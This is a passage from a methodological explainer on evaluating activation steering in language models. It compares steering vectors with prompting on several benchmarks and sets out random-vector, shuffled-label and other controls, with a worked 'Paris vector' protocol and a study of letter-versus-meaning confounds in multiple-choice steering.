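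Among these studies, CCS has the strongest recent result for a plain added vector, but it also falls short of prompting on AxBench. In Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.84, against 1.03 for a one-sentence instruction to focus on the concept. On personality traits and emotions, CCS beat prompting in all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested. For emotions in Gemma, CCS scored 89.4 out of 100 and prompting 76.7. Steering may work better for qualities that affect the whole manner of an answer, while an instruction works well for a topic like fishing or Paris.

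The effect of CCS may also last longer than that of a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93 to 80 per cent with CCS and from 91 to 71 per cent with a system prompt. With an ordinary difference of means, it fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model got stuck in repetition. The experiment covered only five concepts and 30 conversations per method, so the difference between CCS and prompting is less certain than the drop with the difference of means.

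Some trained methods now beat prompting on AxBench. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network called FLAS that takes a description of a concept and calculates, in three steps, a separate change to each token's activation. They tested it at one fixed strength on concepts it hadn't seen in training. It scored 1.015 in Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.762, and 1.113 in Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.091. The difference is large in the smaller model but could be chance in the larger one, since the 95 per cent confidence interval in the smaller model extended about 0.046 either side of the score.

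FLAS is very different from adding a Paris vector, though. It uses a separate network, which has 98 million parameters in the version for the smaller model, and Jin and colleagues trained it on answers for up to 16,000 concepts. If the farmer ends up in Paris in the output, that may come partly from what the network learned about writing such answers, and not from a direction for Paris in the original model.

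Yang and colleagues used SteerScope, a broader set of tests, to compare 23 methods on the two Gemma models. A-PSR had the best results on AxBench's measures. It was introduced as steering that mimics prompting, and it uses trained directions at every layer and varies the strength by token. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts. All ratings run from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unsteered model.

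| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR gets more of the concept into the text than prompting does, but its answers drift further from the request. When Yang and colleagues also counted side effects on other abilities, every steering method that produced more of the concept than prompting did more harm. That trade-off may be acceptable if the aim is to fill a story with references to Paris.

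Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair competitor because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who wants text about Paris. But losing to prompting isn't evidence that a vector fails to insert a concept. The prompt contains the word "Paris", so its score indicates how well the model can work the concept into an answer when the concept is certainly available. In the goat story, that score gives the researcher a realistic target for the vector.

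### Prompts where steering fails

An average can also hide the prompts on which a vector backfires. Suppose the vector raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.4 on six prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on four. The average change is

(6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.2) / 10 = +0.16

which looks like a modest success, although steering made things worse on 40 per cent of the prompts. An AxBench average of 0.24 is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from a quarter of the concepts working almost every time, or from every concept working occasionally.

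Tan and colleagues documented this problem in 2024. According to Braun's summary, the reliability of steering depended heavily on the behaviour, some behaviours couldn't be steered at all, and vectors often failed on prompts unlike those used to build them. Braun then looked for ways to predict which vectors would be reliable, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

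Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions, and when activations from examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Researchers can check both properties before steering, so the properties are useful as warnings. However, a vector that passes the check may not represent the right concept, since a consistent difference in prompt length would also help it pass.

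Braun also built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So even if a Paris vector is reliable, a vector pointing in a different direction may work equally well.

### The same animal every time

Steered answers can each get full marks and still, as a set, cover very little of the concept. If the target is "animals" and every answer mentions a cat, AxBench cannot penalise the repetition. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) adds a rating for variety. A language model lists the animals in the answers and sorts them into categories such as birds and mammals. The rating then measures how evenly the answers are spread across the animals and across the categories.

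Appapogu and colleagues use Shannon entropy to measure how varied the answers are. For eight answers, the entropy is 0 bits if all name cats, 1 bit if four name cats and four name dogs, and 3 bits if each names a different animal. They normalise the entropy for animals and for categories, add the two to get a rating from 0 to 2, and include it in the harmonic mean with AxBench's three ratings.

They tested ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four models. Adding a fixed vector in the usual way often reduced the answers to a small set of examples. They therefore moved each activation part of the way towards a chosen point s:

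h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

They drew many such points from the region each method had identified for the concept. Unlike in ordinary steering, a strength of 1 replaces the old activation completely.

Methods that described the concept as a region with several dimensions, centred on its average activation, did better than methods with a single direction. In Gemma-3-1B, the best of them scored 1.59 overall, against 1.04 for a single difference of means. Much of the improvement came from using the right centre. Points picked at random around it scored 1.39 in this model, though they did much worse in the other three. Prompting scored only 0.98 in Gemma-3-1B, mainly because the model often failed to include the concept. Prompting was generally the best method in the larger models, but in Gemma-3-27B a curve fitted through the days of the week scored 1.93 on that concept, against 1.87 for prompting.

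Variety of detail matters even for a single city like Paris. We could generate a hundred steered stories and list the details in them. If all of them include the Eiffel Tower and none includes the Métro, a hospital or a traffic jam, the vector may have captured little more than a tourist image of the city. Comparing the list with stories from a prompted model would show whether the narrowness comes from the vector or from the model.

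### Side effects on other abilities

A vector that puts Paris into a story may also make the model worse at arithmetic, which wouldn't show in the story. SteerScope includes eleven measures of side effects. Yang and colleagues test relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, detailed instruction following, truthfulness and two kinds of social bias. They also record how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. They convert each change to a fraction of the measure's full range and average the eleven fractions.

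At the steering strength with the best AxBench-style score, A-PSR had an average side effect of 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one. An average of 0.12 could mean that all eleven measures fell by 12 percentage points, or that two fell by 66 points each and the other nine didn't change. The ranking of methods also varied between measures, especially in the smaller model, so a researcher who cares about a particular ability needs the score for that ability.

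Weighting the eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no other method both produced more of the concept than prompting and had smaller side effects. With weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger one.

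Side effects also depend on the language of the request. Yang and colleagues tested vectors built from English examples on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, difference of means raised the concept rating by 0.31, the same as in English, but the loss in relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. If they had measured only the concept, the vector would have appeared to transfer perfectly. With FLAS, the gain in the concept rating itself fell from 1.06 in English to 0.47 in the other languages.

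Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. In Gemma-2-2B, some vectors raised scores on a general knowledge test at low strengths. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the improvement disappeared or became a loss, so it depended on the vector's direction and didn't come from just any small disturbance. They suggest that the injected concept and the tested ability overlap inside the model. If so, a Paris vector might help with a question about French history because the topics are related, but it might also affect a question about chemistry for reasons unrelated to Paris.

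## Comparing the concept vector with random vectors and other controls

If injecting a Paris vector puts Paris into the goat story, another intervention might have done the same. A control is a second intervention that shares only some features of the Paris injection. If the control doesn't put Paris into the story, the shared features alone can't explain the effect.

| Control | In the Paris test | Explanation it rules out |
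|---|---|---|
| No injection | The same prompts and random seeds, with nothing added | The model would have written about Paris anyway |
| Norm-matched random vector | A random direction, scaled to the length of the Paris vector | Any added vector of that length has this effect |
| Random vector matched to the spread of real activations | A random direction that favours the dimensions in which activations vary most | Any disturbance in the dimensions that the model uses has this effect |
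| Shuffled labels | The same texts and recipe, with "Paris" and "baseline" swapped at random within pairs | The texts or the recipe have this effect, whatever the labels |
| Another concept's vector | A vector for Tokyo, Rome or bread, at the same length | Any meaningful vector, or any city's vector, has this effect |
| Reversed sign | The Paris vector subtracted instead of added | Disturbing the model along this line has the same effect in either direction |
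| A prompt that names the concept | A request for a story set in Paris, with nothing added | A low score for the vector comes from a weak model or a poor measure |

The prompt is a positive control, so it should succeed. If the model can't write a story set in Paris when asked, or the judge doesn't detect the setting when it does, we can learn little about the vector from a poor steering score.

A bug in the intervention code could also change the text. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes four extra control interventions that should have no effect, such as adding a vector of zeros or replacing an activation with itself.

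### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to everything

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction we care about. Take d perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions. By Pythagoras, the squares of a vector's cosines with those directions add up to 1. A random vector favours none of them, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and the typical size of a cosine is

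1/√d

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed steering vector has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of values in each activation. For d = 4,096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, drew 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, where d = 5,120. The directions' cosines with a real steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.0141, close to the predicted 0.0140.

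A random vector of length 50 therefore moves an activation only about 0.8 units towards Paris or away from it, whereas a Paris vector of the same length moves it 50 units. That makes the random vector a clean control, since it contains almost no Paris. But it also contains very little of anything else. Imagine that the later layers respond to only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. The random vector would then have about

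50 × √(100/4,096) = 7.8

units in the dimensions that matter, and the rest of its length would have no effect. A Paris vector built from real activations might lie entirely within those 100 dimensions. Beating the random vector would then show that the Paris vector points somewhere the model responds to, which a vector for bread might do equally well.

### When the baseline measures the width of the model

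The weakness is easiest to see when researchers delete a direction instead of adding one. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry then removed each concept's direction from the activations and measured how well the activations still separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Across 472 pairs of a concept and a model, this reduced the separation by 66.3 per cent on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07 per cent. In the typical pair, removing the concept's direction had about 2,550 times the effect of removing a random one.

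That large ratio mostly reflects the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared cosine of 1/d with the concept's direction, so deleting that random direction should remove roughly 1/d of the separation. For the models in the study, 1/d ranges from 0.02 to 0.195 per cent, and the measured 0.07 per cent falls inside that range. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio, even if the model represents the concept no better. Henry points this out and doesn't treat the ratio as a measure of effect size.

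Henry relies instead on the concept's direction having beaten all ten random directions in every one of the 472 pairs. This test is also fairly easy to pass. The 472 pairs leave out 21 in which deleting the concept's direction didn't reduce the separation at all. A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 with the concept's direction would remove about 1 per cent of the separation, which is 14 times the random average. The 66.3 per cent is good evidence that the direction carries much of the separation, but the comparison with random directions adds little to it, and another concept's direction would have been a stricter control.

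Adding a random vector is different because its full length enters the residual stream. This may change the output considerably or not at all, so researchers have to measure the effect.

### Equal length, unequal disturbance

In one recent experiment, adding random vectors appeared to do nothing. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector for explaining things by analogy, using the difference between prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that ask for a literal explanation. An LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 for the quality of the analogy, fluency and relevance, and Xu took the harmonic mean. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT on 300 new topics:

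| Condition | Analogy quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal prompt, no injection | 2.74 | 3.22 |
| Literal prompt, analogy vector | 3.53 | 3.94 |
| Prompt that asks for an analogy | 4.38 | 4.54 |

With random vectors of the same length, the overall score stayed at about 3.22 at every strength from 0 to 2. The concept vector produced a little over half the improvement that asking for an analogy did. Subtracting it on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the analogy rating from 3.22 to 2.41, as expected. In a smaller test on three models, fifteen human raters ranked the three conditions in the same order for analogy quality.

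However, the random vector disturbed the same model much less than the analogy vector did, even though the two had the same length. The analogy vector made the score collapse at strengths of 1.5 and above, while the random vector caused no visible harm at a strength of 2. The flat baseline therefore can't show what an equally severe disturbance would do. This matters less at a strength of 1, where the analogy vector raised both the fluency and analogy ratings, which a mere disturbance would be unlikely to do.

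Xu chose the layer using 100 separate topics, but seems to have chosen the steering strength that gave the best results on the test topics. This could slightly inflate the analogy vector's score, but it can't explain the gap between that vector and the random vectors, which had no effect at any strength.

### Tougher random vectors

One remedy is to draw random vectors that resemble the model's activations. A researcher can generate artificial activations with the same average and spread as real ones, then subtract one artificial activation from another. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes this, along with a simpler version that takes the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. An earlier method pushed the current activation towards a random one, which subtracted part of the current activation as well as adding something random, so its effect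 combined the two changes.

Even a random vector with the same spread as real activations isn't equivalent to a real one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output after a smaller push than pushing it towards a random point from the distribution of activations. The difference between two real activations is therefore probably a stricter control than a random vector.

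Another remedy is to match vectors by how much they disturb the model's output instead of by length. Luo and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They adjusted the strength of every vector until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, and compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with three families of 320 random vectors. The real vector raised the margin of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23.

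| Family of random vectors | Spread of cosines with the real vector (standard deviation) | Effect that 5% of the vectors exceeded | Vectors that matched or beat the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Directions within the eight dimensions of greatest variation | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The vectors in the first row raised the margin by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect. Perhaps any disturbance of this size weakens the model's tendency to agree with the user. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed that quarter of the effect to the concept. The tougher families came much closer to matching the real vector's effect, so an experiment that used only the first family would have greatly overstated how unusual the real vector was.

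### Why shuffled labels can reproduce the concept

Shuffling the labels keeps the texts and the recipe the same, but it often fails to remove the concept. For example, the two pairs of equal-length prompts used earlier have differences of (4, 0, −2) and (4, 0, 2), which average to the Paris vector, (4, 0, 0). Swapping the labels in just one pair cancels Paris and leaves only formality. Swapping neither pair's labels gives the Paris vector again, and swapping both gives its exact reverse, so half of the four possible shuffles contain only Paris.

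Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem. With 100 pairs, random swaps cancel about nine tenths of the part that the differences share. The parts that vary from pair to pair shrink as well, and scaling the result back to full length enlarges everything again. Luo and colleagues show that the cosines of shuffled vectors with the real one have a spread of roughly

typical length of a difference along the real vector / typical length of a difference

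In the example, this is 4/√20 = 0.89. For the sycophancy vector, the formula gave 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the spread in simulated shuffles was between 0.44 and 0.92.

All four shuffled vectors that matched the real one were near copies of it, with cosines above 0.8, so they don't show that a vector without the concept works equally well. The experiment still failed to show that the real vector beats its shuffled versions at the 1 per cent level, the standard Luo and colleagues had set in advance. In a later experiment they swapped exactly eight pairs in every block of sixteen, which should cancel most of what the differences share. A vector that switches the output from English to French passed all the comparisons in two models, so the test can be passed, though it is strict.

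*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a broader comparison on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj fixed 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength, and compared each with 20 random vectors from each of three families. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with less than 0.005 for each family of random vectors.

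Raj found that the real vector was above the 97.5th percentile of its random vectors in 105 of 109 cases when matching them by length, in 92 when matching them by disturbance, and in only 79 when shuffling the labels. The three families look equally harmless by that average because shuffled vectors push towards the behaviour about as often as away from it, so their strong effects cancel out.

### Near neighbours and reversed signs

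A vector can have a large effect without being a near copy of the real one. When Luo and colleagues pooled their 960 random vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85 per cent. The exact figures may not carry over to other cases, because the pooled families differ in other ways and the test covered one behaviour at one layer. They still give reason for caution about using another concept's vector as a control. Wang and colleagues built vectors for "bank" using different comparison words, and these too had cosines of only 0.3 to 0.4 with one another. If city vectors behave similarly, a Rome vector with a cosine of 0.3 with the Paris vector could have much of the same effect, so researchers who report that comparison should also report the cosine.

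Near neighbours are still useful controls. In the function-vector experiments on Qwen, a random vector scored far below the real one, but three other meaningful vectors scored above the real one. A researcher needs both a near neighbour such as Rome, to test whether the effect is specific to Paris, and a distant concept such as bread, to test whether it is specific to cities.

Reversing the vector's sign reverses its direction but keeps its length and the line it lies on. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the margin by 3.90, almost as much as adding it had raised it, so the vector passed this test.

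Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found a case where reversing the vector's sign revealed a problem that comparing it with a random vector did not. They wanted to control how many social events, meaning events that change the relationships between characters, a story contains. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, they generated 30 stories per condition. At the two highest strengths, adding the vector and subtracting it each reduced the share of social events by the same amount, because every story in both conditions degenerated into text with no events. No stories degenerated with a random vector of equal length. A researcher who had only subtracted the vector and compared the result with a random one would have seen a drop of 24 to 26 percentage points that looked specific to the concept.

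Testing some explanations requires different prompts rather than different vectors. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user asserts the right answer. They tested two models with two scoring methods. The sycophancy vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but worsened it in three of them when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict people, which no comparison with random vectors would reveal. The equivalent test for a Paris vector is to ask for a story where Paris would be wrong, such as one that must take place entirely on a mountain.

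### When a random vector changes the result

Jung and colleagues ran their main experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B, with 100 stories per condition at each steering strength. They used one random vector, exactly perpendicular to the social-events vector. The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points. One unit of strength is the standard deviation of unsteered activations along the social-events vector.

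| Strength | Random vector against no injection | Social vector added, against no injection | Social vector added, against random | Social vector subtracted, against no injection | Social vector subtracted, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | +6.7 | −13.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | +23.7 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | +33.9 | −32.7 | −24.9 |

The random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at a strength of 32, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain either drop. The social vector had much larger effects in both directions, so the main finding holds. However, the social vector is better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with no injection, and the reverse is true when it is compared with the random vector.

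At a strength of 8, whether the social vector has a statistically significant effect depends on the baseline. The effect was not significant compared with no injection, but it was compared with the random vector, because the random vector happened to lower the score. If the random vector had instead raised the score by 3.1 points, the social vector's advantage over it would have been only half a point.

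One hundred stories give a fairly precise estimate of what this random vector does, but no information about the next one, which might shift the score by 7 points the other way or not at all. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control. Removing that limitation would require more random vectors, since more stories would only refine the estimate for this one.

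In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used 50 random vectors at each of three layers of Gemma-3-4B. They studied sparse autoencoder features that make a role-play character or a narrator behave like the model's default assistant, for example by asking whether it can help. They steered with each feature on 12 prompts and generated 72 texts, in six groups of 12. An LLM judge looked for the most coherent change, and a feature passed if at least two groups each had at least 10 texts showing that change.

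Random vectors passed this test surprisingly often:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors that passed, of 50 | 36 (72%) | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| Random vectors that produced the assistant persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selected features that produced the assistant persona | 8 of 108 | 5 of 225 | 2 of 196 |

A stable effect is poor evidence that a vector represents a concept. Most of the random vectors that passed had no consistent theme across the groups, but a few did. The judge and the researchers labelled these with terms such as "melancholic", "burdens" and "simplification". If researchers name the concept only after reading the steered text, they can find one in a random vector. Self-reports have a similar problem, since models have sometimes reported noticing an injected concept when the vector was random.

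The zeros in the middle row are more useful because they concern an effect that the researchers had already defined. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because the assistant persona was rare even among the selected features. If random vectors produced it at the same rates, we would expect only three or four cases among the 86 random vectors that passed, and we would see none about 3 per cent of the time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from layer 9, because a zero at layer 22 was likely whether or not random vectors can produce the persona.

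### How many random vectors to use

Suppose the Paris vector were just another random vector. If we compared it with k others, each of the k + 1 vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The Paris vector would therefore come first by luck with probability 1/(k + 1). More generally, the one-sided p-value is

p = (1 + number of random vectors that do at least as well) / (k + 1)

and it can never be smaller than 1/(k + 1), however large the effect.

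| Random vectors | Smallest possible p-value | Experiment that used this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Jung and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.17 | *What Does Activation Steering Control?* |
| 10 | 0.09 | Henry |
| 19 | 0.05 | |
| 20 | 0.048 | Raj |
| 99 | 0.01 | |
| 320 | 0.003 | Luo and colleagues |

Testing several families or concepts requires more vectors. Luo and colleagues began with 100 vectors in each of three families. After correcting for the three comparisons, their smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01. They needed about 300 vectors per family and used 320. A researcher testing 24 concepts at an overall level of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.05/24 or lower for each concept, which requires at least 479 random vectors.

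These limits apply to each vector separately. Henry's ten random directions can't give a p-value below 0.09 for any single pair, but the concept's direction outperformed them in all 472 pairs, which is obviously not luck. Averages over many cases can also be stable with few random vectors. For example, in the experiments that re-encoded the answers, the average standardised effect for the original encoding was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever of five random vectors the researchers subtracted. Using few random vectors is a problem for claims about one concept in one model, as in the Paris test.

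A small p-value is also evidence only that the concept vector outperforms the kind of random vector it was compared with. Outperforming 999 vectors with completely random directions gives p = 0.001, but may be less informative than outperforming 19 vectors that resemble real activations.

Researchers should report the effect of every random vector, not only the average. Suppose the Paris vector raises the margin by 3, and 19 random vectors raise it by 0.2 on average. If all 19 effects lie between −0.5 and 1, the Paris vector's effect is much larger than any of them, and p = 1/20 = 0.05. But if two random vectors raise the margin by 3.5 and the others lower it slightly, the average can still be 0.2, while p is 3/20 = 0.15. Those two vectors would also be worth examining, since they might reveal an easy way to get Paris into the text without a Paris vector.

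### A protocol for the Paris vector

A complete test could go as follows.

1. **Choose the settings without using Paris.** Build vectors for 20 other concepts, such as Cairo, weddings and bread, with the recipe planned for Paris. Try different layers and strengths on a set of practice prompts, and pick the combination that gives the best average rating for the concept and fluency together. Then stop adjusting.
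2. **Write down the measure and the pass rule.** Prepare 50 new story prompts that don't mention Paris but could plausibly lead there. Count the stories that are fluent, follow the prompt and make sensible use of Paris. Decide which comparisons the vector has to win, as Wu, Zhao and Chen did when they required random vectors to fail where the concept's own vector succeeded.
3. **Build the controls.** Draw 99 random vectors with the length of the Paris vector, 99 that match the spread of real activations, and 99 with shuffled labels, swapping exactly half of the pairs each time. Add vectors for Tokyo, Rome and bread. Adjust the strengths so that every vector disturbs unrelated text equally, and record each vector's cosine with the Paris vector.
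4. **Generate and score the stories.** Use the same 50 prompts and random seeds in every condition, which comes to about 15,000 stories. Shuffle them before scoring so that the judge can't tell which condition a story came from.
5. **Compare the whole set of results.** Show the score of every control vector, and report the Paris vector's effect as a share of what the prompt achieves.

The first step works only if settings carry over to new data. In Raj's experiment, the intended effect carried over almost perfectly, averaging 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. Side effects were less predictable. Of 24 settings that lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy on each of three general benchmarks, only 9 stayed within that limit on new questions. Raj used the same behaviours throughout, and carrying settings over to a new concept is harder. The researcher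 should therefore recheck fluency and other abilities with the Paris vector.

With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Condition | Stories that use Paris, of 50 |
|---|---|
| No injection | 1 |
| Prompt that asks for Paris | 46 |
| Paris vector | 31 |
| 99 random vectors of the same length | 0 to 3 |
| 99 random vectors matched to real activations | 0 to 6 |
| 99 vectors from shuffled labels | 0 to 14, and one with 32 |
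| Tokyo vector | 2 |
| Rome vector | 9 |
| Bread vector | 1 |

The Paris vector has (31 − 1)/(46 − 1), or two thirds, of the effect of asking for Paris. Its p-values against the three families are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. Luo and colleagues use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. All three corrected p-values are 0.03, which is significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

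If the shuffled vector that scored 32 has a cosine of 0.8 with the Paris vector, it is nearly a copy, and its score is unsurprising. If the cosine is close to 0, something else in the texts can steer the model toward Paris. Perhaps some of them are travel writing, and the shuffled vector encodes that.

The researcher should subtract the Paris vector while the model answers the prompts that ask for Paris, rather than in these stories, where a score of 1 out of 50 can barely fall. A drop from 46 to 20, in stories that remain fluent, would be good evidence that the direction affects the output when subtracted as well as when added.

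The Rome vector's nine stories suggest that part of the effect comes from something the two cities share, such as being a European capital. The difference of 22 stories between the two vectors is therefore a better estimate of the effect specific to Paris than the difference of 30 between the Paris vector and no injection.

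## Whether the vector carries the concept, a word or an answer format

A Paris vector can outperform every random vector and yet carry only the word "Paris", or the letter of the correct answer on a multiple-choice test. Comparison with random vectors can't rule out either possibility, because they contain as little of the word or the letter as they do of the concept. The researcher has to test the same vector differently, for example by assigning the letters to different answers or by asking a question whose answer depends on Paris but isn't a word about Paris.

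### Giving the letters new meanings

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* does this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. The prompt describes the scene, lists three answers (A for taboo, B for normal, C for expected) and asks for one letter. The experimenters built three difference-of-means vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected) from pairs like the engineer and the chef, using activations from the last token before the answer. They added the vectors at the same token, about three quarters of the way through four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

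Suppose the vector from taboo to expected makes "C" more likely and "A" less likely. The model may now regard the behaviour as more acceptable, or it may just favour "C". Nobody can tell which while C means expected. The experimenters therefore froze the vector, the layer and the strength, and changed what the letters stood for. When A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal, the same steered run gives two different scores:

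letter effect = change in log p(C) − change in log p(A)

meaning effect = change in log p(A) − change in log p(B)

The letter effect uses the letters that meant expected and taboo when the experimenters built the vector, and the meaning effect uses the letters that mean expected and taboo now. These are the averages over the three vectors and four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

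| A, B and C now mean | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors kept pushing towards the original letters under all five reassignments, and under two of them they pushed slightly away from the label they were supposed to promote. A researcher who had tested only the original letters would have seen an effect of 4.63, well above the random controls, and attributed all of it to the model's concept of social acceptability.

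The vectors could still carry some meaning despite the −0.33. A vector that carried only letters might raise "C" by 2 and lower "A" by 2, for a letter effect of 4. In the second row of the table, its meaning effect would be −2 − 0 = −2, because A now means expected and B hasn't moved. The other two letter-only vectors would give the same ratio in that row, so letter-only vectors with a letter effect of 3.00 would have a meaning effect of −1.50. The actual −0.33 is well above that. If we treat the result as the sum of a letter part and a meaning part, they come to about 3.8 and 1.6. This estimate is rough, since the two parts should add up to 4.63 under the original letters but add up to 5.3.

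Much of the meaning effect probably comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In a larger test that also varied the order of the answers and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, Qwen had a meaning effect of 2.20 and a letter effect of 1.55. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the meaning effect was between 0.08 and 0.53, and the letter effect was 2.5 to 7 times as large. The same test showed that the letter mattered more than its place in the list. The vectors also encoded something a little more general than "C", because they still pushed the models towards "Z" and "3", though much more weakly. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

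The letter effect remained larger on the 309 pairs that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six assignments. Difficulty following the new letters therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although the models' average accuracies were only 47 to 51 per cent, where guessing gives 33.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To find which part of each vector was responsible, the experimenters calculated, for each practice prompt, the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase one letter's logit relative to another's. Between 2 and 16 such directions accounted for most of this sensitivity. The experimenters then split each steering vector into the part lying within those directions and the remainder.

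| Part of the vector | Share of squared norm | Share of the letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| Within the letter-sensitive directions | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| The remainder | 84.6% | 1.0% |

The letter-sensitive directions were chosen for their influence on letters, so their effect on letters was expected. A vector made from those sensitivities alone, with no information about social norms, had about twice the letter effect of the real one. The split also showed that the other 84.6 per cent had almost no effect on the letters, so a vector's length, or its similarity to another vector, can be a poor guide to how it works. Removing the letter-sensitive part didn't make the steering follow the meaning any better, so the remainder wasn't a clean vector for social norms.

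The letters got into the vector because the prompt listed them before the experimenters recorded the activation. When they recorded it at the end of the scene, before the model had read the list of answers, the letter effect dropped by 98.3 per cent. The layer made a large difference too. The next table gives changes in probability, averaged over the five reassignments, with the vectors scaled to the same length at every layer:

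| Depth in the model | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the models' layers, the meaning effect was about twice the letter effect, but by three quarters of the way through, the meaning effect had disappeared. With the original letters, the total effect was largest at that later depth, so a researcher who chose the layer by the usual multiple-choice score would have picked one where the vector carried letters rather than meaning.

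### Where the meaning won

In a second dataset, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the letter had a larger effect than the meaning under all five reassignments, but for Qwen the meaning again had the larger effect. The earlier dataset, on which the meaning always had the larger effect, was Social Chemistry 101, where models rate actions as bad, ok or good.

The difference may come from the layers or the pairs rather than the subject matter. For Social Chemistry 101, the experimenters steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the model, where the NormBank vectors also followed the meaning. The Social Chemistry 101 pairs also compared unrelated actions instead of one behaviour in two contexts. Someone would have to run both datasets at the same layers to find out which matters.

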